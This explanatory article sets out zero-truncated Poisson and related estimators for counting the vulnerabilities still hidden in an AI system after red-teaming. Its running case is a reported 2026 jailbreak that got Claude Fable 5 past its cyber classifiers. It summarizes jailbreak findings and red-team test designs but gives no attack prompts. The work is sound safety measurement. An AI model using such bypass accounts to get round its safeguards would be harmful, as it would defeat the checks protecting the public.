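# The zero-truncated Poisson model for undiscovered vulnerabilities in an AI system after red-teaming

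## Red-team findings and the zero-truncated Poisson distribution

The zero-truncated Poisson distribution describes a count that is recorded only when it is at least one. A hospital's patient file, for instance, lists only people who have visited at least once. Similarly, the records from red-teaming an AI system list only the vulnerabilities that testers found at least once. Those who decide whether to release the system want to know how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered, and the distribution is one way of estimating that number from the records.

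### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of trusted organisations. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that check each exchange and block requests that look like work on a cyberattack.

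Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that bypassed these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials and the Treasury secretary on 11 June. On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both offline for everyone. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary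 from a Washington think tank, describes this as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

The severity of the jailbreak is still disputed. Anthropic ran the same tasks on weaker models and found that many could identify the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's findings, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders would ask. Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

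Anthropic's disclosures about its testing are more useful evidence of what else was hidden. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a broad range of forbidden requests. In the launch announcement three days earlier, Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but that the UK institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief testing window. CNAS, drawing on the model's technical documentation, reports that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and had extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within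 days.

Anthropic also suspected that no company could yet make a perfectly resistant model, and thought it likely that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, White House officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Taken literally, this would require the number of remaining jailbreaks to be zero.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of attempts. That percentage does not measure how many other techniques exist, and there is some evidence that others did. 0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty for AI systems, tries all the jailbreaks in its catalogue on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that eleven of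 them worked on Fable 5 before the suspension, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Claude Opus 4.7. 0DIN sells scanning tools, and Hall does not describe what each of the eleven unlocked, so the figure is weak evidence of danger. It is better evidence that other techniques existed, because even if the eleven included Amazon's, ten others worked too.

### Red teams, vulnerabilities and reports

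A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. With a language model, much of the work is writing prompts and reading the responses. Some red-teamers work for the developer, some work for government institutes, and others are outsiders who are paid for the findings they submit through a bug bounty.

Red-teamers look for vulnerabilities, which are distinct weaknesses, such as jailbreaks, that let someone make an AI system do what its safeguards should prevent. In the Fable 5 case, the press also used "vulnerability" for the software flaws that the model identified in other people's code. Fable 5's own vulnerability was the opening in its safeguards. According to Anthropic, Amazon had found one such opening, which counts as one vulnerability however many software flaws the model identified through it.

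"Distinct" needs a rule as well. If two prompts use the same trick in different words, a tester who counts prompts has two vulnerabilities and a tester who counts tricks has one. Someone else might count the safeguards that failed, or the forbidden behaviours that came out. Any of these rules can work, but a total means nothing until its author states which one applies. Even "universal" shifts between sources. CNAS uses it for a jailbreak that works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields, while Anthropic's statement applied it to a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. And a search that turns up no universal jailbreak leaves the number of narrow ones open. (How grave each one is makes a separate question, for which Anthropic and its partners have drafted a severity scale.)

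A report is one tester's record of one vulnerability. When two testers record the same vulnerability, the later report is a duplicate. Duplicates are a nuisance to an engineer with a queue of problems to fix, but they are the most useful part of the record for a statistician estimating how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered. In the Fable 5 case, Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on 11 and 12 June. Axios did not report what those companies had found, and Anthropic understood that the government had seen only one potential jailbreak. Suppose, though, that six companies had tested the model separately and each had filed a report. An official who heard only that six companies had complained would not know whether they had all found the same jailbreak. Six reports of the same jailbreak would suggest that there was little else to find at that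 level of effort, while six reports of different jailbreaks would suggest that many more remained.

### The Poisson distribution

Turning that intuition into a number requires a model of how many reports a vulnerability is likely to get. The Poisson distribution is the usual starting point for counts of events that have many opportunities to happen and a small chance at each.

Suppose 100 testers each have a 1% chance of reporting a particular vulnerability, independently of one another. The average number of reports is 100 × 0.01 = 1, but the probability that all 100 testers miss the vulnerability is 0.99^100, or about 0.366. Similar calculations give probabilities of about 0.370 for exactly one report and 0.185 for exactly two.

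The Poisson distribution replaces these calculations with a formula that needs only the average, written λ (lambda):

P(K = k) = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!

Here K is the count, k is any value it can take (0, 1, 2 and so on), e is the constant 2.718…, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1. For λ = 1 the formula gives 0.368 for no reports, 0.368 for one and 0.184 for two, all within 0.002 of the exact figures. The mean and variance of the distribution are both λ. Setting k to 0 gives e^(−λ), the probability that the vulnerability gets no reports.

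The example assumes that the testers do not influence one another and, when the same λ is used for a whole set of vulnerabilities, that every vulnerability in the set is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is obviously true of red-teaming.

### Truncation

Suppose a system has 1,000 vulnerabilities like the one above, each with λ = 1. About 368 get no reports, 368 get one, 184 get two, 61 get three, 15 get four and 4 get five or more. The developer's file therefore lists about 632 vulnerabilities and is missing the other 368.

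To describe the counts in the file, one needs the probability of each count given that the count is at least one. By the ordinary rule for conditional probability, this is the Poisson probability of k divided by the probability of any count other than zero, which is 1 − e^(−λ):

P(K = k | K ≥ 1) = λ^k e^(−λ) / (k! (1 − e^(−λ))), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

This is the zero-truncated Poisson distribution, also called the positive or conditional Poisson distribution. For λ = 1, it compares with the ordinary Poisson distribution as follows.

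| Reports of a vulnerability | Poisson | Zero-truncated Poisson | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0 | −0.368 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.582 | +0.214 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.291 | +0.107 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.097 | +0.036 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.024 | +0.009 |
| 5 or more | 0.004 | 0.006 | +0.002 |

The last column redistributes the 0.368 probability of zero among the remaining counts. Dividing by 0.632 multiplies every remaining entry by about 1.58, so each count gains probability in proportion to what it already had. One report is therefore still twice as likely as two, as it was before truncation.

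Truncation also moves the mean. The 368 unreported vulnerabilities contributed nothing to the total number of reports, so that total is still about 1,000, but it now belongs to 632 vulnerabilities instead of 1,000. The average in the file is 1,000/632, or 1.58 reports each. In general the mean of the zero-truncated distribution is

λ / (1 − e^(−λ)),

which is always larger than λ. A developer who averages the file and takes 1.58 for the true λ will think that the testing was more thorough than it was. An ordinary Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.58 puts the unreported share at about 21%, when the real share in this example is 37%. Avoiding that mistake, by finding the λ whose truncated mean matches the file, is the basis for estimating the hidden number from reports.

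The effect of truncation depends on λ. At λ = 5, fewer than 1% of vulnerabilities go unreported and those in the file average 5.03 reports each, so one could ignore the correction. At λ = 0.1, about 90% go unreported and those in the file average 1.05 reports each, since nearly all of them have only one.

Truncation also changes the spread of the counts. For λ = 1, the variance of the truncated counts is 0.66, well below their mean of 1.58. Analysts often test whether data are Poisson by checking that the mean and variance are roughly equal. Truncated counts will fail that check even when the full set of counts, zeros included, is exactly Poisson.

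### Zero inflation

The zero-truncated Poisson distribution is for data in which zeros are never recorded, whereas the zero-inflated Poisson distribution, another standard adjustment, is for data with more recorded zeros than a Poisson distribution would produce.

0DIN's catalogue can illustrate the difference. Suppose that the company tried each of its known jailbreaks many times on a new model and wrote down how often each one worked. A jailbreak that never worked would stand in the record with a 0 beside it. There might be a great many of these, because some old techniques have no chance at all against a new model, while others could have worked and happened not to. The zero-inflated Poisson distribution describes such a mixture. With probability π the count is certain to be zero, and otherwise it follows the Poisson formula, so that

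P(K = 0) = π + (1 − π) e^(−λ).

For λ = 1 and π = 0.3, the probability of a zero rises from 0.368 to 0.558. An analyst who can observe the zeros can detect the excess and estimate π. Bug bounty reports don't allow this, because they cover only vulnerabilities that someone found.

The two problems can occur together, and then truncation hides the inflation. Suppose these testers cannot reach 30% of a system's vulnerabilities, perhaps because those appear only in a language that none of the testers speaks, and the rest follow a Poisson distribution with λ = 1. The probability of each count of one or more is then multiplied by 0.7, and so is the probability that a vulnerability enters the file. Dividing the first by the second cancels the 0.7, so the counts in the file follow exactly the zero-truncated column of the table above. But 56% of the vulnerabilities are hidden, while the formula would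 give 37%. Even a perfect fit between the zero-truncated distribution and a file of reports cannot rule out a group of vulnerabilities that these testers could never have found.

### The two counts

So far, K has been the number of reports a vulnerability receives. K = 0 means that nobody reported the vulnerability, and λ is the mean number of reports per vulnerability, including unreported ones.

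K can also stand for the number of vulnerabilities in a system. A zero then means a system with no vulnerabilities, which is what the White House reportedly wanted, and a single confirmed find rules it out. The parameter is now the expected number of vulnerabilities per system, written μ (mu) to distinguish it from λ. The formula is the same with μ in place of λ, but there is much less data for estimating μ. A file with 632 vulnerabilities provides 632 counts for estimating λ, whereas Fable 5 is one system and provides only one draw from the distribution of vulnerabilities per system. A value for μ therefore has to come largely from evidence other than the find itself.

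## What one confirmed find implies about the vulnerabilities still hidden

After testers confirm one vulnerability, the expected number still hidden depends both on μ, the expected number of vulnerabilities in the system, and on how likely testers were to find each one. Taking the mean of the zero-truncated distribution for that μ and subtracting one usually gives the wrong number, because that mean is conditioned only on the system having at least one vulnerability, not on testers having found one.

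### Splitting a Poisson total

Suppose the total number of vulnerabilities in a system, N, follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and testers find each one with probability p, independently of the others. Let D be the number they find and U the number still hidden, so N = D + U.

Both μ and p depend on what counts as a vulnerability. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), red-teamers tested classifier safeguards by looking for a single method that would get a model to answer eight forbidden questions. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half of what a model without safeguards scored, and an attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. If the best attack succeeded on only five, D would be zero.

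For testers to find d vulnerabilities and miss u, the system has to contain d + u of them and the testing has to split them in that way:

P(D = d, U = u) = [μ^(d+u) e^(−μ) / (d+u)!] × [(d+u)! / (d! u!)] × p^d (1−p)^u

The first bracket is the Poisson probability of the total. The second counts the ways of choosing which d vulnerabilities the testers find, and the last term is the probability of any one such choice. The two (d+u)! terms cancel. Since e^(−μ) equals e^(−μp) × e^(−μ(1−p)), the rest can be regrouped as

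P(D = d, U = u) = [(μp)^d e^(−μp) / d!] × [(μ(1−p))^u e^(−μ(1−p)) / u!].

Each bracket is now a Poisson formula, one involving only d and the other only u. So D and U are independent Poisson variables with means μp and μ(1−p). Statisticians call this result thinning. *Data fission* (2021) lists it as standard and uses it to split an observed count into two independent parts.

If μ and p are known, the number of finds carries no information about the number still hidden. For example, if μ = 2 and p = 0.5, testers would find nothing in about 3,679 of 10,000 systems, one vulnerability in 3,679, two in 1,839 and three or more in 803. The systems in each group would still have an average of one hidden vulnerability. (The values in this and the worked examples below are invented for illustration, and the results are calculated from the formulas.)

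This happens because two effects cancel. A system in which testers find something probably had more vulnerabilities to begin with, but the ones they found are no longer hidden. The expected total is 1 after no finds, 2 after one and 5 after four, so the expected number still hidden is 1 each time. Testing reduces that number from 2 to 1 whatever the testers find.

The same arithmetic applies when testers find nothing. Of the 3,679 systems with no finds, only about 1,353 have no vulnerabilities, so 63% still have at least one. With p = 0.1 instead of 0.5, the share rises to 83%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns, without using a model, that a red team's failure to identify risks does not imply that the risks are low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources.

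The exact cancellation is peculiar to the Poisson distribution. Assunção and Ferrari, in *Detection of spatial pattern through independence of thinned processes*, give an elementary proof of this, which they credit originally to Moran in 1952. The key step compares two outcomes with the same total: no finds with u + 1 hidden, and one find with u hidden. If D and U are independent, dividing the probability of one outcome by that of the other eliminates the unknown probability of the total and leaves

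P(U = u+1) / P(U = u) = c / (u+1),

where c does not depend on u. Only Poisson probabilities have this ratio, so U must be Poisson. The same argument applies to D, and the sum of two independent Poisson variables is Poisson too. Nehring (2014), in *A Characterization of the Poisson Process revisited*, proves the corresponding result for whole patterns of points, where it matters which points survive as well as how many. Anyone who thinks that finds never change the expected number of hidden vulnerabilities is therefore committed to a Poisson total with a known mean.

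### "Has one", "found some" and "found one"

With μ = 2 and p = 0.5, there are three statements that an official might hear about a system and easily confuse.

Knowing that the system has at least one vulnerability (N ≥ 1) rules out only N = 0. The expected total is then the truncated mean, 2/(1 − e^(−2)) = 2.31.

Testers finding at least one vulnerability (D ≥ 1) is a stronger condition than the system having at least one, because it also excludes systems whose vulnerabilities the testers all missed. Given D ≥ 1, the expected number found is 1/(1 − e^(−1)) ≈ 1.58. The expected number hidden is still 1, so the expected total is 2.58.

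If testers found exactly one (D = 1), the expected total is 1 + 1 = 2.

| What the analyst knows | Expected total | Expected found | Expected hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only μ and p | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| N ≥ 1 | 2.31 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| D ≥ 1 | 2.58 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| D = 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Subtracting one from the truncated mean of 2.31 gives 1.31 hidden vulnerabilities, but the right answer is 1. The truncated mean is an average over every system with a vulnerability, including those in which testers found nothing and those in which they found three or four. Subtracting one treats all of these as if testers had found exactly one. This shortcut can also give too low an estimate. With p = 0.1, the right answer is 1.8, but the shortcut still gives 1.31 because it does not depend on p.

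The shortcut works for one kind of testing, in which the testers search until they find one vulnerability, however long that takes, and then stop. They would find exactly one vulnerability in every system that had any, so N ≥ 1 and D = 1 would be the same event. But this assumes that the testers never give up, and it averages over quick and slow searches. If the analyst knows how long the search took, a quick find implies more hidden vulnerabilities than a slow one, because the testers searched less before stopping.

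### What the analyst believed beforehand

So far the analyst has known μ exactly, which is a strong assumption. In the next example, three analysts all expect a system to have two vulnerabilities and know that p = 0.5.

The first knows that the total is exactly two, perhaps because someone planted two flaws for a training exercise. Each find leaves one fewer.

The second thinks that the total is Poisson with μ = 2, so finds change nothing.

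The third also thinks that the total is Poisson but is unsure of μ. A convenient way to describe this uncertainty is a gamma distribution, a family of distributions over positive numbers with a shape a and a rate b. Its mean is a/b and its density is proportional to μ^(a−1) e^(−bμ). The probability of d finds is proportional to μ^d e^(−μp), and multiplying the two gives μ^(a+d−1) e^(−(b+p)μ), which is another gamma distribution with shape a + d and rate b + p. The expected value of μ is now (a + d)/(b + p). A fraction 1 − p of the vulnerabilities stays hidden, so

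E[U | D = d] = (a + d)(1 − p) / (b + p).

*Data fission* has an equivalent result for the negative binomial distribution, which is the distribution of a Poisson count whose mean is itself gamma-distributed.

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the third analyst expects two vulnerabilities but would not be surprised by none or by six. The three analysts would expect these numbers to remain hidden:

| Finds | Total fixed at 2 | Poisson, μ = 2 | Poisson, μ uncertain |
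|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | impossible | 1 | 2.5 |

The analysts agree after exactly one find, because each expected one. For the analyst with an uncertain μ, finding more vulnerabilities than expected raises the estimate of how many remain hidden, and finding fewer lowers it. The wording of a report also matters more to this analyst, who expects 1.0 hidden vulnerabilities after reading "testers found one" but 1.5 after reading "testers found at least one".

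The estimate moves more when μ was more uncertain before the red-teaming. With a = 100 and b = 50, the mean is still two, but the analyst is nearly sure of μ, so the expected hidden number rises only from 0.99 after no finds to 1.03 after four.

A more general formula covers all three cases. The covariance of D and U is positive if large values of one tend to come with large values of the other, and negative if they tend to come with small values. When every vulnerability has the same chance p of discovery,

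Cov(D, U) = p(1 − p)(Var N − E N).

Finds should raise or lower the estimate depending on whether the analyst's variance for the total is above or below its mean. A fixed total has no variance, a Poisson total has a variance equal to its mean, and uncertainty about μ adds to the variance.

Some evidence suggests that the third analyst's view is the most realistic for AI systems. 0DIN's counts of working jailbreaks on three Claude models (11, 91 and 130) are much further apart than three draws from one Poisson distribution would be, since a mean of 77 implies a standard deviation of about 9. The comparison is rough because 0DIN may have collected many of its techniques on older models. But it suggests that μ varies a lot between systems. If so, someone assessing a new system should be unsure of its μ and should take a surprisingly large number of finds as a sign that more remain.

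What officials should have concluded from Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 depends on how many vulnerabilities they had expected testers to find by then. Someone who had expected none should have raised their estimate of how many remained, while someone who had expected several should have lowered it. Two officials could therefore agree on every fact about the jailbreak and still disagree about how many vulnerabilities were left.

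### One count and two unknowns

All of these calculations assume that p is known. If it isn't, it can't be estimated from a single value of D, because the distribution of D depends only on the product μp. A system with μ = 2 and p = 0.5 and a system with μ = 100 and p = 0.01 both have μp = 1, so D has the same distribution in both. But the expected number of vulnerabilities still hidden is 1 in the first system and 99 in the second.

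A prior for μ only partly solves this. With the same gamma prior as above (a = 1, b = 0.5), the expected number of hidden vulnerabilities after one find is 1.0 if p = 0.5 but 3.9 if p = 0.01.

Ecologists have the same problem when they count animals that are easy to miss. Huynh and Hwang (2023), in *N_c-mixture occupancy model*, consider surveys that record whether a species was seen at a site on each of several visits. If a new set of animals is present each time, the chance of a sighting is 1 − e^(−μr), where μ is the mean number of animals and r is the chance of detecting each one. The data then determine the product μr, but not μ or r separately. Huynh and Hwang can separate the two if at least some of the same animals stay from visit to visit. Red-teamers can similarly use repeated reports of the same vulnerability to separate the number of vulnerabilities from the chance of finding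 each one.

*Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) describes a related problem with records that contain only sightings. A standard Poisson model fitted to these records gives a total abundance for the species that exactly equals the number of records, and the paper warns against treating this figure as an estimate of abundance. Similarly, an analyst who fits a Poisson distribution to a single D finds that the best-fitting value of μp is D, which they already knew.

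The amount of testing, such as the thousands of hours spent on Fable 5, does not give p directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results also depend on who is in the red team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and whether the model has access to tools. In conventional software, Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues, in *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, tested a deliberately vulnerable web application and logged the time they spent on each tool and technique. Models that used this breakdown predicted later discoveries significantly better than a model without it, so the effect of an hour of testing evidently depends on the kind of testing.

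Even measuring the effort takes some judgement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* excludes users from its total of red-teaming queries if the classifiers refused 5% or fewer of their queries, since those users may not have been red-teaming.

### When to truncate

Truncation is the right correction when a system enters the data only if testers found something in it. For example, if μp = 1 for every AI system, those in a database of systems with confirmed jailbreaks will average 1.58 finds each. Vulnerabilities in a file of reports have the same average number of reports when λ = 1, and the same correction applies. Here the condition is D ≥ 1 and the parameter is μp, so the database omits systems with ten vulnerabilities that nobody has found as well as systems with none.

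Truncation is a mistake if the analyst picked the systems in advance and would have recorded a zero. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions for its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. FAR.AI measured the cost of a reliable jailbreak rather than the number of vulnerabilities, but suppose each broken model counted as one find. The average over all four models would be 0.5, but an analyst who dropped the two that held and fitted a truncated distribution to the other two would estimate μp as zero.

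That strange estimate comes from the form of the truncated likelihood, the probability of the observed count at each possible value of the parameter. Writing θ for μp, the likelihood of a single D = 1 is

θe^(−θ) / (1 − e^(−θ)) = θ / (e^θ − 1).

The zero-truncated likelihood of exactly one find, θ/(e^θ − 1), is 0.31 at θ = 2, 0.58 at θ = 1 and 0.95 at θ = 0.1, and it approaches 1 as θ approaches zero. The ordinary Poisson likelihood, θe^(−θ), peaks at θ = 1. The two differ because the truncated model assumes at least one find, so the analyst can't count the find itself as evidence against a small θ. The only remaining evidence is that testers found one vulnerability rather than two or more, which is more probable when θ is smaller.

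An estimate of zero for μp should not reassure anyone, because a tiny μp could mean either that the system has hardly any vulnerabilities or that it has a great many and the testers had almost no chance of finding any given one.

Estimating the number of vulnerabilities still hidden in Fable 5 doesn't require truncation, even though the system became a public controversy because of a find. If μ and p are known and D = 1, the analyst learns nothing more from the fact that the system got attention because D was at least one. Truncation matters when someone uses a list of publicised jailbreaks to estimate how many finds to expect in AI systems generally.

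### Fixed and Poisson totals in software reliability

Software engineers had a version of this argument decades before anyone red-teamed a language model. In Jelinski and Moranda's 1972 model, a program starts with a fixed but unknown number of faults, N. Each fault causes a failure after a random time, independently of the others and at the same rate r, and programmers then remove it. Goel and Okumoto's 1979 model can be derived the same way, except that the initial number of faults follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ.

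In both models, the chance of having found a given fault by time t is p = 1 − e^(−rt), but the failure rates differ. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, the rate after d finds is (N − d)r, so it drops each time programmers remove a fault. In the Goel–Okumoto model, the rate is μre^(−rt), which falls steadily with time and does not depend on how many faults have turned up. This is the difference between the first two analysts above.

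*Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth* (Miller, 1985) shows that a single debugging run cannot reveal which model is right, however long it lasts. Given the number of failures up to some time, the two models predict the same pattern of failure times. The only other evidence is the number itself, which is one draw from either a binomial or a Poisson distribution, with the scale unknown either way. Miller credits Langberg and Singpurwalla with first noticing this, and adds that outside information, such as a bound on the total, could distinguish the models. So the analyst has to rely on outside information or an assumption to decide whether finds should lower the estimate of what remains.

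The dates of the finds can help separate μ from p. If effort is steady and finds become rarer, the rate of decline gives an estimate of r and therefore of p. Without a decline, the dates help little, because μ(1 − e^(−rt)) is then close to μrt and we can again estimate only a product, here μr.

In *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, Alhazmi and Malaiya tested several models on published operating-system vulnerabilities, including the Goel–Okumoto curve, which Rescorla had earlier applied to security flaws. The 88 vulnerabilities then known in Windows XP had accumulated in almost a straight line. The Goel–Okumoto curve fitted them well, but so did two other models, and data in a straight line gives very little information about where discoveries will level off. Discoveries in Windows 95 had already levelled off, but the Goel–Okumoto curve fitted to them was nearly straight and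 diverged from the data towards the end. Raftery (1986), in *Inference and prediction for a general order statistic model*, notes that the standard method of estimation can even give an infinite number of faults.

When these models do give a finite answer, it tends to be too low. Raftery compared the Jelinski–Moranda model with an alternative in which faults can become harder to detect as debugging proceeds. On 31 failures from a naval data system, neither model did markedly better. On 136 failures from a command and control system, the alternative fitted better and implied that many more faults remained than the Jelinski–Moranda model did. Raftery also calculated what each model would have predicted after the first 99 failures in a third record of 107. The Jelinski–Moranda model gave a probability below 1 in 10,000 of eight or more further failures, while the alternative gave 18%. Eight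 more occurred. After all 107, the Jelinski–Moranda model put the probability that the program was free of faults at 95%, compared with 27% for the alternative.

*A Bayesian modification to the Jelinski-Moranda software reliability growth model* also reports that the original model's predictions are often grossly inaccurate. The modified version sometimes predicted better, but both models tended to be optimistic, which the paper attributes to an implausible assumption they share.

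Raftery's comparison suggests that the problem comes from assuming a single rate r for every fault. The thinning result still holds when vulnerabilities have unequal chances of discovery, as long as p is their average chance and the vulnerabilities are otherwise independent. But an estimate that relies on finds becoming rarer is unreliable in that case, because finds also become rarer when only the hard vulnerabilities are left.

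## Estimating the hidden number from repeated finds

Duplicate reports can supply the missing information about p, the chance of finding a given vulnerability. An analyst can fit a zero-truncated Poisson distribution to the number of reports per vulnerability to estimate f0, the number of vulnerabilities with no report.

The method's main attraction is that the analyst needs only a list of distinct vulnerabilities and the number of reports of each, with no prior for μ, dates or record of the hours worked. If each vulnerability gets λ reports on average, then p is 1 − e^(−λ), and the analyst can estimate λ from the report counts.

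The testers can also differ in skill. Van der Heijden, Bustami and colleagues note in *Point and interval estimation of the population size* that a count can still be Poisson if the chance of an event varies from one opportunity to the next, and that the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. One file can therefore combine reports from experts and beginners, or from busy and quiet weeks.

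### Assumptions

The method makes five assumptions, and breaking them can push the estimate in either direction.

- Independence: one tester's finding a vulnerability does not change the chance that another reports it. M'Kendrick (1926), in *Applications of Mathematics to Medical Problems*, pictured people moving along a row of compartments, for no attacks of a disease, one attack, two attacks and so on. The Poisson distribution follows if the chance of moving on is the same in every compartment. If testers copy a jailbreak once someone has reported it, that chance rises after the first report and the estimate of f0 will be too low.
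- Homogeneity: every vulnerability is equally easy to find, so one λ applies to all of them. If some are harder to find than others, the estimate tends to be too low.
- Closed population: the system neither gains nor loses vulnerabilities during the testing. If the developer fixes each vulnerability as soon as someone reports it, later testers cannot report it again, and the estimate will be too high.
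- Correct matching: the analyst recognises when two reports describe the same vulnerability. Missed matches make the estimate too high and false matches make it too low.
- Recorded duplicates: the file keeps every repeat. A bug bounty that deletes duplicates leaves one report per vulnerability, and the estimate is then infinite.

Chlebicki and Beręsewicz (2024) call independence "a rather naive assumption" in *singleRcapture*, which describes software for this kind of estimate. They also point out that the estimated total covers only units that had some chance of being listed, so it leaves out vulnerabilities the testers could not have found.

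### Deriving the estimator

Let n be the number of distinct vulnerabilities in the file and S the total number of reports. The estimate of λ is the value that makes the truncated mean equal to the average number of reports per listed vulnerability:

S/n = λ / (1 − e^(−λ)).

This is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the λ under which the counts in the file are most probable. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of their probability is

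S log λ − nλ − n log(1 − e^(−λ)).

Its slope with respect to λ is S/λ − n/(1 − e^(−λ)), and setting this to zero gives the same equation.

The equation has no simple algebraic solution, but an analyst can solve it with a pocket calculator. Meng, in *The EM algorithm and medical studies*, rewrites it as λ = (S/n)(1 − e^(−λ)). The analyst puts a guess into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess and repeats until the value stops changing. A natural first guess is S/n, which would be the average if the file were complete. A Poisson distribution with that mean implies that some vulnerabilities are missing, so the true average must be lower. The lower average implies that even more are missing, and the corrections get smaller with each round. Meng shows that any positive first guess leads to the right answer.

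The rest is short. If the system has N vulnerabilities, testers should find about N(1 − e^(−λ)) of them. Setting this equal to n gives N = n/(1 − e^(−λ)), and subtracting the n known vulnerabilities gives

f0 = n e^(−λ) / (1 − e^(−λ)).

Equivalently, each known vulnerability represents 1/p vulnerabilities in the system, where p is the chance that testers would find any given one. If p were 50%, each known vulnerability would represent two, itself and one that testers missed.

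### An example with 40 vulnerabilities

Suppose that thirty testers attack a system and file 67 reports, which the analyst matches to 40 distinct vulnerabilities. Of these, 22 have one report, 11 have two, 5 have three and 2 have four. So f1 = 22, f2 = 11, f3 = 5 and f4 = 2, and

S = 22 + (2 × 11) + (3 × 5) + (4 × 2) = 67.

The average is S/n = 67/40 = 1.675. Starting from that value, Meng's procedure gives 1.36, 1.25, 1.19 and so on, and settles at λ ≈ 1.14. Without rounding, e^(−λ) is 0.320, so

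f0 = 40 × 0.320 / 0.680 ≈ 19.

The testers have found about 40 of 59 vulnerabilities, or 68%.

The analyst can check the model by comparing the observed counts with those that it gives for λ = 1.14 and a total of 59:

| Reports | Observed vulnerabilities | Fitted vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not observable | 18.8 |
| 1 | 22 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 11 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0.4 |

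The fit is good, but the figures are invented. With real data, a large gap in one of the lower rows would be a reason to distrust the top row. A small gap would be weaker evidence for trusting it, because the top row extrapolates to a count nobody can observe.

Matching errors can change the estimate substantially in a file of this size. Suppose the analyst missed five duplicates, and so listed five vulnerabilities with two reports each as ten with one report each. The file would then contain 45 vulnerabilities, still with 67 reports, and the estimate of f0 would rise from 19 to 33. The rule for counting vulnerabilities as distinct therefore affects the estimated hidden number as well as the known one.

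The estimate also depends on the number of testers, because thirty testers can report one vulnerability at most thirty times, whereas a Poisson count has no upper limit. For thirty equally skilled testers, an exact calculation with the zero-truncated binomial distribution gives 18 hidden vulnerabilities instead of 19. With five testers, the same file would give only 11. The Poisson formula suits a large group of testers who each have a small chance of finding any given vulnerability, but the binomial version is better for a small team.

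### The uncertainty of the estimate

*Estimating the Zero Class from a Truncated Poisson Sample* (1973) proved that a large-sample estimate of the missing zeros is approximately normally distributed, which makes it possible to give a confidence interval. Van der Heijden and colleagues split the variance of the estimated total into two parts. One comes from uncertainty about λ, and the other from luck in which vulnerabilities the testers happened to find. In the example these are about 32 and 28. Their sum simplifies to

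Var(N) ≈ N / (e^λ − λ − 1).

With N = 58.8 and λ = 1.14, the variance is about 60 and the standard error, its square root, is 7.7. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Since the analyst knows n exactly, f0 has the same uncertainty as N, and its interval runs from about 4 to about 34.

That interval is symmetrical, but with estimates like this, large underestimates tend to be more likely than large overestimates. Chlebicki and Beręsewicz describe an alternative that assumes the logarithm of the hidden number is roughly normal. For the same file, it gives an interval from 9 to 41. Someone deciding whether to release the system might care most about the upper end, which differs by seven vulnerabilities between these two standard methods.

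The variance formula also explains what makes an estimate precise. Multiplying its top and bottom by e^(−λ) turns it into

Var(N) ≈ N × P(K = 0) / P(K ≥ 2).

So precision depends on how many vulnerabilities have at least two reports, and a long list without repeats is of little use. For a system with 1,000 vulnerabilities, the formula gives:

| λ | Found | Hidden | Two or more reports | Standard error |
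|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | 905 | 5 | 440 |
| 1 | 632 | 368 | 264 | 37 |
| 5 | 993 | 7 | 960 | 3 |

In the first row, the testers found 95 vulnerabilities, more than twice as many as in the worked example. But they found only about five of them more than once, and the standard error is 44% of the total, compared with 13% in the example. The method is therefore least precise after light testing, when the hidden number is largest.

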